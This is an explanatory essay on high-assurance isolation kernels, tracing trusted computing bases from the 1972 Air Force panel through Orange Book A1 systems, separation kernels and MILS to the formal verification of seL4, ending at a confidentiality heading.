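# How far high-assurance isolation kernels show that a single trusted base can be made safe

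## What is a trusted base, and why try to make it small?

An operating system shares a computer's processor, memory and devices among programs. Its kernel is the part that runs with full control of the processor and decides what the other programs may do. An isolation kernel is designed mainly to keep programs apart, so that a fault or an attack in one does not reach the rest. This isolation holds even if everything else on the machine is buggy or hostile, provided that the kernel and the hardware are correct. Since 2009, a few of these kernels have come with computer-checked mathematical proofs of their correctness. The best known, seL4, runs in autonomous aircraft and commercial electric cars, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an article by one of the kernel's creators.

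### What only the kernel can do

A modern processor has at least two modes. Applications run in user mode, where the processor will not execute certain instructions. The kernel runs in kernel mode, where the processor executes all instructions. The operations reserved for kernel mode include pausing the processor, changing the memory mappings, moving data to and from devices, and disabling interrupts (*Dual Mode Execution*, University of Washington course notes).

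An application that needs a file therefore has to go through the kernel, by a system call. *Mechanism* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), a chapter of a standard operating-systems textbook, describes the steps. The machine starts in kernel mode, and the kernel gives the processor a table with the addresses of the kernel's handling routines. Later, an application puts the number of the service it needs in an agreed place and executes a trap instruction. The processor saves the application's state, switches to kernel mode and jumps to the routine in the table. The application supplies a number rather than an address because with an address it could jump into the file-access code just after the permission check. When the kernel has done the work, or rejected the request, it returns the processor to user mode. A hardware timer also interrupts the running program at fixed intervals and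 returns control to the kernel, so a program in an endless loop cannot keep the processor.

Memory needs a different mechanism, since programs use it constantly and the kernel cannot step in each time. Programs in user mode use only virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses through a page table. The kernel maintains a separate table for each program. According to notes from the University of Virginia, a register holds the location of the current table, and its value changes at every switch between programs. Each entry also has permission bits for reading, writing and executing, and a bit for kernel access.

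### One program tries to read another's memory

*Paging*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes a toy machine with 16-byte pages. A program reads virtual address 21, which is byte 5 of its page 1 (both counts start at zero). The program's page table places page 1 in frame 7 of physical memory, so the processor fetches physical byte 7 × 16 + 5 = 117.

Now suppose a second program keeps a password in frame 1, starting at physical byte 21. The first program is hostile and reads address 21. It gets physical byte 117, which holds its own data. No other address it tries will lead to frame 1 either, because no entry in its page table does. If it tries an address with no valid entry, the processor traps to the kernel, which will probably terminate the program. The processor does all the checking, using a table that the kernel wrote.

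The attacker might instead try to change the table or point the register at a forged one. Either attempt causes a trap, because the kernel keeps the tables in memory that user programs don't have permission to write, and loading the register is a privileged operation.

A third route goes through the kernel itself. The system call for writing to a file takes the address of some data, and the kernel copies that data into the file. The hostile program can pass an address inside the kernel's own region. The processor allows the read because the kernel runs in kernel mode, so the only remaining protection is kernel code that checks whether the address lies in the caller's memory. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau point out that the kernel's region usually includes all of the machine's physical memory. If a programmer forgot the check, the attacker could therefore copy any other program's memory,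 including the password, into a file.

A fault in the kernel defeats every protection above it, because the hardware enforces whatever page tables the kernel has written and exempts the kernel itself. Heiser (2025) writes in *The seL4 Microkernel* that if something goes wrong in privileged code, "there's nothing to stop the damage". An attacker whose code runs in kernel mode can rewrite the page tables, read an encryption program's keys and disable a virus scanner, even if both programs are well written. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), the English version of a 2012 survey, compares security functions on top of a vulnerable operating system to castles built on sand.

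### Trusted and trustworthy

The trusted base of a system, also called the trusted computing base or TCB, is all the hardware and software whose failure can break the system's security. In the example above, it includes the processor, the page tables and the whole kernel. It also includes the compiler that translated the kernel's source code into machine instructions, because a compiler bug could remove the address check even though the source code contains it. The hostile program is outside the base, and so is any ordinary application whose failure would expose only its own data.

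*Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces the word "trusted" through the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria of 1985 and the usage of that decade, when it described components that "can hurt you". Components were called trustworthy if they came with evidence that they would not. By this definition, a kernel that nobody has ever examined is fully trusted, because everything depends on it. Gollmann writes that trusted bases "do not guarantee trust, they ask for it", and complains that later writers blurred the distinction between trusted and trustworthy.

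People still blur the distinction between how much depends on a component and the reasons for relying on it. Heiser writes that formal verification takes the seL4 kernel out of the trusted base, since users need only trust mathematics, the assumptions of the proof and the hardware. In the older usage, the kernel stays in the trusted base. A proof supplies evidence about the kernel, but if one of the assumptions is false and the kernel misbehaves, the damage is just as great as it would be without the proof. The older usage seems better for judging how safe a system is, because it keeps the distinction clear.

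### The three demands of 1972

The standard account of what a trusted base must achieve comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the report of a panel that advised the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted single computers to serve people with different security clearances, including some who could write and run any program they liked. No commercial system could do this safely. Teams of authorised attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried, and the panel thought that even a failed attack would have left the system's security unknown. Walker (1980), writing from inside the Defense Department in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, likewise argued that however many flaws a search finds, one more may remain.

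The panel therefore wanted a mechanism whose security people could establish by analysis. It proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what the user behind it may do. The panel made three demands of any such mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the monitor, its checks are worth nothing.
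- It must always be invoked. If the checks do not apply to some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same demands.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests that are certain to be complete. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own memory. But programs had to rely on the supervisor (now called the kernel) for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the supervisor is counted as part of the monitor, the monitor contained 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Successful break-ins had already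 shown that it was not tamper-proof.

The GCOS case illustrates most of the argument for a small trusted base. Any code the check does not cover becomes part of the base, and a conventional operating system has a great deal of such code.

Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, compared the monitor to a guard in a hallway who escorts clerks between their offices and the vaults where the files are. The guard is useless if the offices have connecting doors. Likewise, the system around the monitor must ensure that it is tamper-proof and always invoked, and only correctness is a property of the monitor itself. The monitor therefore needs programs to be separated first, which is all a separation kernel does. It makes the programs on one machine behave as if each had its own machine, connected to the others only by declared channels.

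Rushby also gave the building a single telephone line, shared by callers of every clearance. The operator who connects the calls can leak secrets as easily as a bad guard can, so the operator belongs to the trusted base too. A small kernel does not by itself make the base small, because every program that handles a resource shared by users who must stay apart may have to be included.

The 1972 panel assumed that the system identifies its users reliably, that someone guards the building and that the hardware works. It reported that hardware faults had, in practice, "little security impact except for a few isolated incidents".

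### Ten thousand lines against thirty million

Linux is the obvious example of a general-purpose kernel. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* (sk, 30 June 2026) used four counting tools on a test release of version 7.2 and reports 43.2 million lines across all files, of which about 32.4 million were code. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the verified version of seL4 for 64-bit RISC-V processors had about 10,000 lines in April 2025, and the one for 64-bit Intel-type processors has 16,000. Linux therefore has roughly two to three thousand times as much code as these versions of seL4.

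That comparison overstates the difference for any particular machine. Leemhuis notes in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that more than half of the Linux code consists of drivers, and the driver for AMD's graphics chips alone accounts for about 6.35 million lines. Much of this code is in modules that load only when the matching hardware is present. But the drivers that do load run in kernel mode, so a mistake in any of them is a mistake in the kernel. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Linux, because seL4's count leaves out the drivers and file systems that a useful system needs, which run as separate programs in user mode.

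Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code, which predicts 32,000 to 97,000 bugs in 32.4 million lines and 10 to 30 in 10,000 lines. These figures are crude, and most bugs are of no use to an attacker, but one bad bug in a kernel can be enough for an attack. Heiser also points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on small kernels without such proofs. Small size reduces the number of faults, but its greater value is probably that it makes feasible the complete analysis that the 1972 panel demanded.

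### The means of making it small and checking it

A microkernel is a kernel reduced to the few functions that cannot run outside it. Jochen Liedtke, who designed the first kernel in seL4's family, gave the usual test, which the seL4 Foundation quotes. A concept may stay in the kernel only if moving it out would prevent the system from providing its required functions. File systems, network code and nearly all drivers fail this test, so they run as ordinary programs. An attacker who takes over the network code then controls only that program and whatever it can access, whereas in Linux the attacker would control the whole machine.

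seL4 can serve as a hypervisor, a kernel that runs whole operating systems side by side, each in a virtual machine that behaves like separate hardware. Linux, with its millions of lines of code, can then run as a single contained guest.

seL4 uses capabilities to decide what each program may access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to an object. In seL4, a capability consists of a reference to an object and the rights that go with it, and the kernel keeps it in its own memory, where programs cannot alter it. A user running an untrusted program from the internet can give it one capability to read a particular file and another to write its output. The program can then open nothing else. On Linux, the same program would by default run with all of the user's rights.

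Checking such a kernel completely requires a specification, which states precisely what the code should do, and a proof that the code never does anything else. The proof covers every case the specification describes, including those no tester thought to try. The 1972 panel had already recommended program-proving techniques for this purpose.

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether a proof of a theorem is correct. People still have to construct most of the proof themselves, which Hashimoto and colleagues name as the method's main drawback. The assistant is also one more program to trust. seL4's proofs use Isabelle/HOL, whose checking core has a few tens of thousands of lines, more than the kernel itself. Heiser considers the correctness of this core the least worrying of the assumptions behind the proofs, because the core has checked many other proofs from many fields, and a serious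 error would very likely have come to light.

With an isolation kernel, the security of every program on the machine depends on one component. Proofs of this kind are about the best evidence anyone has produced that such a component is safe, and seL4 has had them since 2009, long enough to have a record in use and under attack. Does that record show that one component can deserve this much trust?

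## What did security kernels achieve before their code could be proved?

seL4 had predecessors. From 1973 on, the US Defense Department paid for several kernels that were to meet the three demands of the 1972 panel. People called them security kernels, because each was to contain all the code that enforced the rules about who may read and write what. The sponsors hoped for mathematical proof as well. With the tools of the time, though, the builders could prove things about a kernel's design and hardly anything about its code.

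The rules came from the military classification system. Bell and La Padula gave them their first and most influential formal version, according to *The MILS Component Integration Approach to Secure Information Sharing* (Boettcher, DeLong and colleagues, 2008). A program may not read data from a level above its own or write data to a level below it. The ban on writing to a lower level guards against hidden hostile code, which could otherwise copy a secret file into an unclassified one without the user noticing.

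A kernel can check every access against both rules and still leak secrets. In an example from Boettcher and colleagues, a hostile program reads a secret and encodes it in its choice of which unclassified files to open. It then gives up access to the secret file, lowers its own level, checks which files it has open and writes out the secret. Every step obeys the rules because the secret travels through the kernel's own records. Engineers call such a leak a covert channel. To find these channels, the builders had to analyse how information moves through the kernel, which required a formal specification.

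### Proved designs and unproved code

The Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) was probably the most ambitious of the early projects. Researchers at SRI International began designing it in 1973 (Neumann and Feiertag, 2003, *PSOS Revisited*). Like seL4, it controlled access with capabilities. *The foundations of a provably secure operating system (PSOS)* (Feiertag and Neumann, 1979) describes a method with formally stated requirements and a formal specification for every module. The project continued until 1983, according to Neumann, and mainly produced specifications and methods rather than a running system.

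Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* lists questions that the PSOS design left open, including how to create the first capability and how to tell from the distribution of capabilities whether the system was in a secure state. There was also no efficient way to find out which users could reach which objects.

The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS) was closer to practical use. Ford Aerospace and Honeywell each attempted a version of UNIX that enforced the military rules. The verification of KSOS relied on information flow analysis, in which a tool searches a specification for forbidden flows. Applying the result to the real machine would also have required a proof that the code matched the specification. Rushby (1981) reports in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* that KSOS had only "illustrative" proofs of this kind, and he thought a full proof would have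 been hugely expensive. If the specification included an address check that a programmer then left out of a system call, the analysis would have missed the error.

### The top class of the Orange Book

In 1983, the Defense Department turned the state of the art into a standard, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. It sorted systems into seven classes, from D, for those that failed, to A1, the highest. Schaefer was one of its main writers and chief scientist of the department's Computer Security Center.

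A1 added few features to the class below it, but it added requirements for formal evidence. The vendor had to supply a formal model of the security policy, a formal specification of the trusted base's top-level interface, and a proof that the specification satisfied the model. The vendor also had to use formal methods to search for covert channels and had to control the distribution of the software. Evidence other than formal proof was enough to show that the code matched the specification.

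A May 1982 draft had a still higher class, A2, which required a machine-checkable method to show that the code conformed to the specification. The draft described A2 as far beyond the state of the art and named no candidate for it. The writers removed A2 in January 1983 because they would have had to redefine it anyway if code verification ever became practical. According to Schaefer, at least one buyer still specified an A2 product so that the product would not become obsolete.

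The writers also changed the third demand of 1972, so that the mechanism had to be sufficiently simple in organisation rather than small. Schaefer explains that small code had turned out not to be simple. The hypervisor of IBM's VM/370, for example, was small, well structured and based on a simple model, yet a team of authorised attackers quickly gained full control of it. Many of the holes were hardware flaws rather than coding mistakes, and the hypervisor had faithfully reproduced them for its virtual machines.

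### Three attempts at A1

Honeywell's SCOMP earned the A1 rating. The evaluation found technical problems, which Honeywell corrected, but Schaefer says that disputes over imprecise wording also took up a great deal of time. Deciding what one requirement meant could take weeks to years. Some vendors abandoned their products during evaluation because the hardware had become obsolete.

Digital Equipment Corporation aimed for an A1 rating with a security kernel for its VAX computers. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes a kernel that ran several virtual machines on one VAX and kept the standard interfaces of Digital's own operating systems, so customers could keep using their applications. Some VAX instructions revealed or changed the state of the machine without causing a trap, so the kernel could not intervene when a virtual machine executed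 them. Digital had to modify the processor's microcode, the low-level program inside the chip that carries out instructions, which made the microcode part of the trusted base. The company then cancelled the project. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) includes the cancellation among its lessons, along with others about layering and verification.

GEMSOS, from Gemini Computers, lasted longest. It ran on ordinary Intel processors and used their four privilege levels to protect the kernel. A 1995 government evaluation report records its A1 rating, and the kernel was still for sale in 2017. *Operating System Security Advantages of GEMSOS Security Kernel Over Other Kernels* (2017), a note by Aesec, which sells the kernel, objects to the claim that seL4 was the first general-purpose kernel with a comprehensive verification, because GEMSOS was verified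 about thirty years earlier. But the claim for seL4 is about verification of its code, whereas A1 required only a proof about a specification.

Aesec also quotes its own Roger Schell, who took part in the 1972 panel and helped to write the Orange Book. According to Schell, at least half a dozen operating systems with security kernels ran for years, some for decades, against nation-state adversaries without a reported security patch. That would be an impressive record for systems without proofs of their code, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a seller, few outsiders could examine these systems, and the operator of a classified network has good reason not to report a flaw.

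Few customers wanted the product. Military rules confused and frustrated users, and Schaefer could not persuade most of the Center's own managers to use the systems on its approved list. Other buyers demanded A1 for closed installations where nearly every user was cleared for nearly all the data and a much lower class would have been enough. A1 also protected less than these buyers may have supposed. It kept data at different security levels apart, but within one level it was no better than any other system at stopping a hostile program from passing on data its user could read.

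### Programs that had to break the rules

A security kernel was supposed to make all other software irrelevant to security. Rushby shows why this failed with the example of a print spooler, the program that queues users' files for the printer. The spooler has to read files of every level, so it runs at the highest level. The queued copies keep their owners' levels, because otherwise ordinary users could not check on their own print jobs. But the spooler then cannot delete a copy after printing it, because deletion is a form of writing and the kernel forbids writing to a lower level.

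The designers solved this by exempting the spooler from the ban on writing down. In KSOS, the exempt programs, called trusted processes, also included backup programs and parts of the network interface. Each one could leak secrets if it was faulty or an attacker took it over. By the 1972 panel's rule, the trusted base now included all of these programs as well as the kernel. Nobody had stated precisely what to prove about them.

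The ACCAT Guard, a military message system, passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages could go up freely, but a security officer had to approve each message going down. The Guard ran on the KSOS kernel, which allowed only upward flow, so its main job depended on trusted processes that were exempt from the kernel's rule. Verifying those processes took far more resources than planned, and Rushby could not see what the kernel had contributed to the Guard's security.

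As the design changed, researchers began calling such systems "trusted" instead of "secure" and replaced the term "security kernel" with "trusted computing base". Schaefer regrets the second change because the new term was vague and the demand for simplicity got lost.

### Separate machines joined by wires

Rushby thought the mistake was making one kernel impose one policy on everything. The rules for a print spooler, for example, depend on the needs of printing as much as on secrecy. He proposed starting the design without a kernel.

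If every user has a private computer whose only connection is a line to a shared file server, the file server is the only component that has to enforce the military rules. It runs one program and needs no operating system. A print server can run on its own machine, with its own line to the file server. It still needs to delete queued files of every level, but it does so through a specific service that the file server offers. Designers can specify that service and check its consequences much more easily than they could with a general exemption from the rules.

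Rushby's second example is a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. A "red" box receives readable data from the computer, a "black" box sends packets to the network, and an encryption unit sits between them. The network needs to read the address on each packet, so a second line from red to black bypasses the encryption. A small program on this line, the censor, passes only what looks like legitimate protocol traffic. The software in the red box is too large to verify, and it may be hostile. As long as there are no other lines, security depends only on the encryption unit and the censor. Even a correct censor doesn't stop every leak, because hostile red software can hide a little data in valid-looking addresses, but the censor can make the leak slow enough to accept.

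Four boxes cost more than one, so the last step is to put all the components on a single processor. A separation kernel does this, and the software in the components must be unable to detect the change. The kernel contains no policy about secrets. The censor and the file server enforce the secrecy policy without needing exemptions from the kernel.

The British Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had already built such a kernel, the Secure User Environment (SUE), for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. It was small because it left out most of what a kernel normally does. Each component had a fixed part of memory and its own devices. The SUE did no scheduling, so a component ran until it gave up the processor. The designers also banned direct memory access, which lets devices bypass memory protection when they read and write memory, and made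 up for the lost speed with special hardware.

### How to prove that the components are separate

Proving directly that a separation kernel allows only the declared channels is awkward, so Rushby suggested cutting those channels first and then proving that the components are completely isolated. In software, a channel is an object that one component can write and another can read. Replacing it with two objects, one for each component, cuts the channel. If the components are then completely isolated, the channel was the only connection between them.

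The information flow analysis used for KSOS could not prove isolation. When a kernel switches from the red component to the black one, it must save red's registers and load black's. The analysis tracked only which component each value belonged to, so it rejected any operation that touched both, even one that was plainly secure. It also could not model interrupts, and handling them was much of the SUE's work.

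Rushby's alternative, proof of separability, starts from what each component can see of the machine. It has six conditions, given here for red:

- When the processor executes an operation for red, red's view changes exactly as it would on a private machine.
- The same operation changes nothing in the view of any other component.
- When one of red's devices is active, the effect on red's view depends only on that activity and on red's view beforehand.
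- Other components' devices change nothing in red's view.
- The output of red's devices depends only on red's view.
- The next operation that the processor executes for red depends only on red's view.

If all six conditions hold for every component, each component behaves as if it were alone. This is closely related to noninterference, which means that one program's actions do not affect what another can observe.

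The 1981 paper sets out a method but does not prove the SUE's code. None of the conditions limits how long a component may hold the processor, so on a machine like the SUE, a component with access to a clock could gain information from how long it had to wait.

### MILS and a market for separation kernels

By the late 1990s, aircraft makers were using kernels that kept programs of different importance apart on one computer. These kernels could switch between programs tens of thousands of times per second or more, which was fast enough to run file systems and network software as separate components. This work led to an approach called MILS, originally short for Multiple Independent Levels of Security.

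In *Separation and Integration in MILS*, Rushby (2008) divides the design into two levels. At the policy level, designers split the system into components so that the trusted ones are as small and simple as possible. At the resource-sharing level, they decide which components will share a processor, a network or a disk, and use separation kernels and similar products to keep them apart. If an encryption device is built as one ordinary program, its security depends on both of its network handlers, the operating system and the compiler's support code. In the MILS version, the two handlers, called red and black, can each run a complete ordinary operating system that nobody trusts. A censor checks data passing from red to black. Black may read only one designated area of the censor's memory, because otherwise it could read data that the censor had not yet checked.

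Boettcher and colleagues reported in 2008 that designs of this kind were proposed or under development for the F-35 fighter, the Zumwalt-class destroyer and the US Army's Future Combat Systems. They hoped for a market in separately evaluated components, where evaluators would judge a whole system largely from the evaluations of its parts. They called this a bold idea and noted that aviation authorities did not certify aircraft systems this way.

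Such a market needed a standard. By then the Common Criteria, an international scheme with evaluation assurance levels from EAL1 to EAL7, had replaced the Orange Book. In this scheme, a protection profile lists the requirements for one kind of product. The National Security Agency (NSA) started work on a profile for separation kernels in 2003 and published it in June 2007. Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote the profile, explain in *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* that they began with the requirements of EAL6, took some from EAL7, including the use of formal methods, and added their own for hardware and secure start-up. The vendor had to provide a formal model of the security policy and test the kernel down to the level of its source code.

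The profile kept trusted processes but made them visible. Whoever configures the system must identify a basic set of permitted information flows that contains no loops. Any program that can move information outside this set counts as trusted and needs a level of assurance that matches the value of the data. Security therefore depends heavily on the configuration, which people outside the kernel's evaluation have to get right. The original proposal required every flow to satisfy two sets of rules, one for components as a whole and one for individual programs and resources. After requests from vendors and instructions from the NSA, the final version allows a configuration to switch off either set.

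Green Hills Software completed an evaluation of its INTEGRITY-178B kernel against the profile, and Aesec knows of no other product that did. Levin and colleagues, who do not name the product, report that it received credit for "EAL6+", although the profile deliberately claims no level. When they asked about this, the US certification body replied that the product's security documents covered the intent of all the EAL6 requirements and some from EAL7. Levin and colleagues objected that nobody had published a method for translating the profile's extra requirements into a level. Their objection concerns the label, which buyers rely on, and not any flaw in the kernel.

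The US government later withdrew the profile. Aesec reports the withdrawal but gives no official reason for it. Aesec argues that because separation kernels enforce no policy for the whole system, every application and every new combination of applications needs its own rigorous evaluation. This extra evaluation is a real drawback of Rushby's design, since the work he took out of the kernel has to be done somewhere. With GEMSOS, untrusted applications cannot break the kernel's policy whatever they do, but this advantage holds only where the built-in policy is the one the system needs, and it would not have suited the ACCAT Guard.

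### What lay behind a certificate

Two projects show what builders did to qualify for the highest levels. The first was a set of encryption gateways much like Rushby's device. *Lessons Learned from Building a High-Assurance Crypto Gateway* (Weissman and Levin, 2011) describes how the team wrote a formal policy model, a formal specification and the code. The team used a theorem prover for the proofs about the model and the specification, but compared the specification with the code by hand, line by line. Specification without matching code could mean a missing security function, and code without matching specification could be a Trojan horse.

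The formal work found errors. In an earlier project for the Defense Department, the customer wanted to be able to suspend the security policy in an emergency. The designers could no longer prove the theorems with this feature, although it had seemed harmless. They then limited it to suspending the permissions that users set for one another, kept the classification rules in force at all times, and completed the proofs.

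In the gateway project, penetration testers found a hole in the design. The gateways exchanged their first encryption keys over the network, on the assumption that no users were connected yet. An attacker could connect early and capture the keys. The team fixed this with a memory card that someone had to insert in person. A proof that assumed no users were connected would not have exposed the hole.

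Management cut off the funding after seven years of work, shortly before certification, because it saw no market. A few months later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that insurgents had used a $26 program to intercept unencrypted video from American drones.

The second project was IBM's Caernarvon, an operating system for smart cards with about 47,000 lines of code, which aimed for EAL7. Karger, McIntosh and colleagues (2010) list what that level required in *Lessons Learned Building the Caernarvon High-Assurance Smart Card Operating System*. Like A1, it required a formal policy model, a formal high-level specification and a proof that the two corresponded. It also required a semi-formal description of every internal function. The developers had to demonstrate, but not prove, that this description matched both the high-level design and the code. The tests had to exercise all of the code.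 The documentation ran to several thousand pages. Formal modelling accounted for about 10 percent of the cost, and testing for 24 percent.

Government buyers had at first asked for highly secure identity cards, but when they bought cards they required only EAL4 or EAL5. The partners kept the project going by separately selling its cryptographic library, which was certified at EAL5+.

Each kind of evidence caught different mistakes. Writing the formal policy model exposed a security problem in the informal one. A code review found a shortcut in the digital signature code that would have let an attacker recover the secret key. Researchers then ran a static analysis tool, which looks for errors in code without executing it, on about 5,000 statements of the file system. It found about a dozen bugs that extensive testing had missed, including variables that the program could use before setting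 them. EAL7 did not require proofs about the code itself, but Karger and colleagues wrote that Caernarvon could certainly benefit from them and pointed to those the seL4 project had just produced.

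## What has been proved about seL4, the most thoroughly verified kernel?

The proofs that the Caernarvon team admired covered the code itself, which neither A1 nor EAL7 required. In 2009, Heiser and twelve colleagues presented a proof in Isabelle/HOL that seL4's C code does only what a formal specification of the kernel allows. That version of seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. By 2013 the group had added security theorems about the specification and a proof about the machine code that the compiler produces. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains how these results connect.

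### From a security policy down to machine code

The proofs link five descriptions of the same kernel. From the top down, they are:

- The security policy, which lists the components of a system and states which of them may change, or learn about, which others.
- The abstract specification, which describes the effect of every system call, interrupt and memory fault. It covers details such as how programs encode their arguments, but not how the kernel achieves the effect. It uses sets, lists and functions.
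- The executable specification, which adds the algorithms and data structures.
- The C code.
- The binary, which contains the instructions that the processor executes.

The developers first wrote the kernel in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation. They connected this prototype to a simulated processor so they could run real programs on it and change the design early. A tool then translated the prototype into the executable specification. An error in this tool would not undermine the result, because the proofs concern the specification it produced, not the Haskell prototype. Programmers then rewrote the kernel in C by hand, partly because a Haskell program needs support code much larger than the kernel.

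### Refinement on one small operation

The proofs below the security policy are all refinement proofs. A behaviour of a machine is a sequence of states that it can pass through, and the two machines have to match only in the part of the state that user programs can see. Let B(M) stand for the set of all behaviours of machine M. A concrete machine C refines an abstract machine A if

B(C) ⊆ B(A).

The concrete machine may do less than the abstract one allows, but never anything else.

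Nobody can compare all possible sequences one by one, so the team used a method called forward simulation. It needs a relation R that connects each concrete state s with the abstract states σ that it can represent. The starting states must be related, and the team must prove the following for every step:

If R(s, σ) holds and the concrete machine can go from s to s′, then the abstract machine can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

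If this is true of every single step, then every sequence of concrete steps has an abstract counterpart, however long it is.

One example is the scheduler, which chooses the next thread to run (a thread is one running strand of a program). In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification has a queue for each priority. The scheduler searches the queues from the highest priority down, removes any thread that is not ready, and switches to the first one that is. The C code does the same with arrays and pointers (variables that hold memory addresses).

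Suppose thread X has priority 9 but is waiting for a message, while threads Y (priority 5) and Z (priority 3) are ready to run. X is still in its scheduling queue. The abstract specification allows a switch to Y, Z or the idle thread. The detailed scheduler finds X, removes it from the queue and switches to Y, so its step matches one that the specification allows.

Suppose a programmer deletes the check for readiness to save time. The kernel would then switch to X, a step that the abstract specification doesn't contain, so the proof would fail. The programmer could keep the shortcut by proving that the queues never contain a waiting thread. A statement like this, which holds before and after every kernel operation, is called an invariant. Invariants take a lot of work to prove because every kernel operation has to preserve them, including operations unrelated to scheduling. The team proved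 more than 150 invariants.

Refinement guarantees only what the more abstract specification requires. A kernel that always picked the idle thread would be useless, but it would still satisfy this part of the abstract specification, because the priority rule appears only in the executable specification.

Some invariants justify shortcuts that look risky. Before seL4 reuses a block of memory, it must be certain that nothing still refers to the objects there. The kernel keeps its capabilities in a family tree, where a capability that comes from another one is its descendant. Instead of searching the whole memory, it checks only whether the capability for the block has descendants. Klein and colleagues give a simplified version of the argument that this is enough:

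1. Every object that refers to another object has a capability somewhere.
2. Any capability for an object inside the block is a descendant of the block's capability.
3. If one object refers to a second, the second contains a reference that leads back to the first.

If the block's capability has no descendants, no capabilities exist for objects in the block, so by the first point these objects contain no references. By the third point, nothing can refer to these objects either, because the objects would then contain a reference back.

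The kernel also has a fast path, a hand-optimised route for the most common kind of message between programs. The fast path does its checks and updates in a different order from the ordinary route. The team proved that the reordering doesn't change the result, so the abstract specification covers the fast path too.

### What functional correctness rules out

The two refinement proofs from the C code up to the abstract specification together establish functional correctness. They cover hostile programs because the model allows a user program, at any moment, to change any memory it can access and make any system call with any arguments.

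Several familiar kinds of attack depend on the kernel doing something its designers never intended. In a buffer overflow, a program supplies more data than the kernel has reserved space for, and the excess overwrites whatever is next to that space. No step of the abstract specification has this effect, so code that allowed it would fail the refinement proof. Code missing the address check in the file-writing example would fail for the same reason.

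Other errors have no defined effect in C, such as a null dereference, in which the program follows a pointer that points to nothing. The formal model of C requires that whenever the program uses a pointer, the pointer is not null and its address suits the type of data. The team had to prove that the kernel never violates these conditions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proof Implies* also lists memory leaks and pointers to the wrong type of data among the errors that the proofs exclude. Every system call finishes, so no program can put the kernel into an endless loop. All of these results depend on assumptions about the hardware and a small amount of unverified code.

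According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Developers have found defects in configurations without proofs, and small ones in each kind of code that the proofs leave out. The Foundation is reporting on its own product, but the code and the proofs have been public since 2014. Since the verified and unverified code belong to the same kernel, the difference in their defect records is good evidence that the proofs are responsible.

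### The faults found in 2009

The verification also gives an unusually exact count of the defects that ordinary development had missed. Before the C proof started in earnest, students had used the kernel in several projects and developers had begun adapting it to Intel-type processors. That work uncovered 16 defects in the code, and the C proof uncovered another 144.

The earlier proof between the two specifications had led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes fixed bugs in the design or its algorithms, and the rest only made the proof easier.

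The design bugs included missing checks on user input, and side effects that broke an invariant partway through an operation. The C bugs were shallower because the programmers were following a design the team had already verified. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or code that someone had forgotten to update. For example, the interrupt controller returned 255 for "no interrupt", but one piece of code tested for 0. Many of these errors could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

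The 160 defects amount to about 18 per thousand lines, far more than the one to three in Heiser's rule of thumb. But this code was young and had seen little use, so the figure is weak evidence about finished products. The comparison between methods is more informative, because the proof found nine times as many defects as use and porting had. The team was also surprised by how many simple typing errors remained in the executable specification, even though they had tested it fairly well.

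Heiser and his co-authors concede that the code still has whatever bugs the specification has. They argue that the specification is easier to examine because its concepts are simpler and, in the same notation, it is a third of the size of the C code. Reading it still does not show whether the kernel keeps programs apart, so establishing that took further theorems.

### Integrity

Integrity means that a component can change only the state its capabilities allow. A running system can contain thousands of kernel objects, so to state this property precisely, the team needed a simpler description of which components hold which rights.

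Developers give each thread and object a label, usually one label per component. The policy p is a graph with the labels as its points and rights such as read, write, send and receive as its arrows. A kernel state s conforms to p if no component has more authority in s than p gives it. For any step of the kernel from s to s′, the team proved:

conforms(p, s) ⇒ conforms(p, s′) and integrity(p, s, s′).

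Here integrity(p, s, s′) means that every difference between the two states is a change that p permits the running component to make. A component may change anything under its own label. It may not change a page of memory that it has only the right to read. If it has the right to send messages to another component, it may wake a thread there that was waiting for one. The other half of the result, conforms(p, s′), is called authority confinement. It ensures that no component gains rights beyond the policy, so the theorem applies again at every later step.

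The policy must not give any component the right to pass capabilities to a component with a different label, or give the running component full control over another. Some useful programs need such powers, just as the print spooler in KSOS needed an exemption. Developers can still apply the theorem to the other components, but they have to verify the powerful ones separately. This improves on KSOS because the policy shows exactly which programs these are and what powers they have.

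The team proved the integrity theorem for the abstract specification, and refinement extended it to the code. This works because integrity is a property of individual executions. Every concrete execution has an abstract counterpart, so if no abstract execution violates integrity, no concrete one can.

### Confidentiality and noninterference

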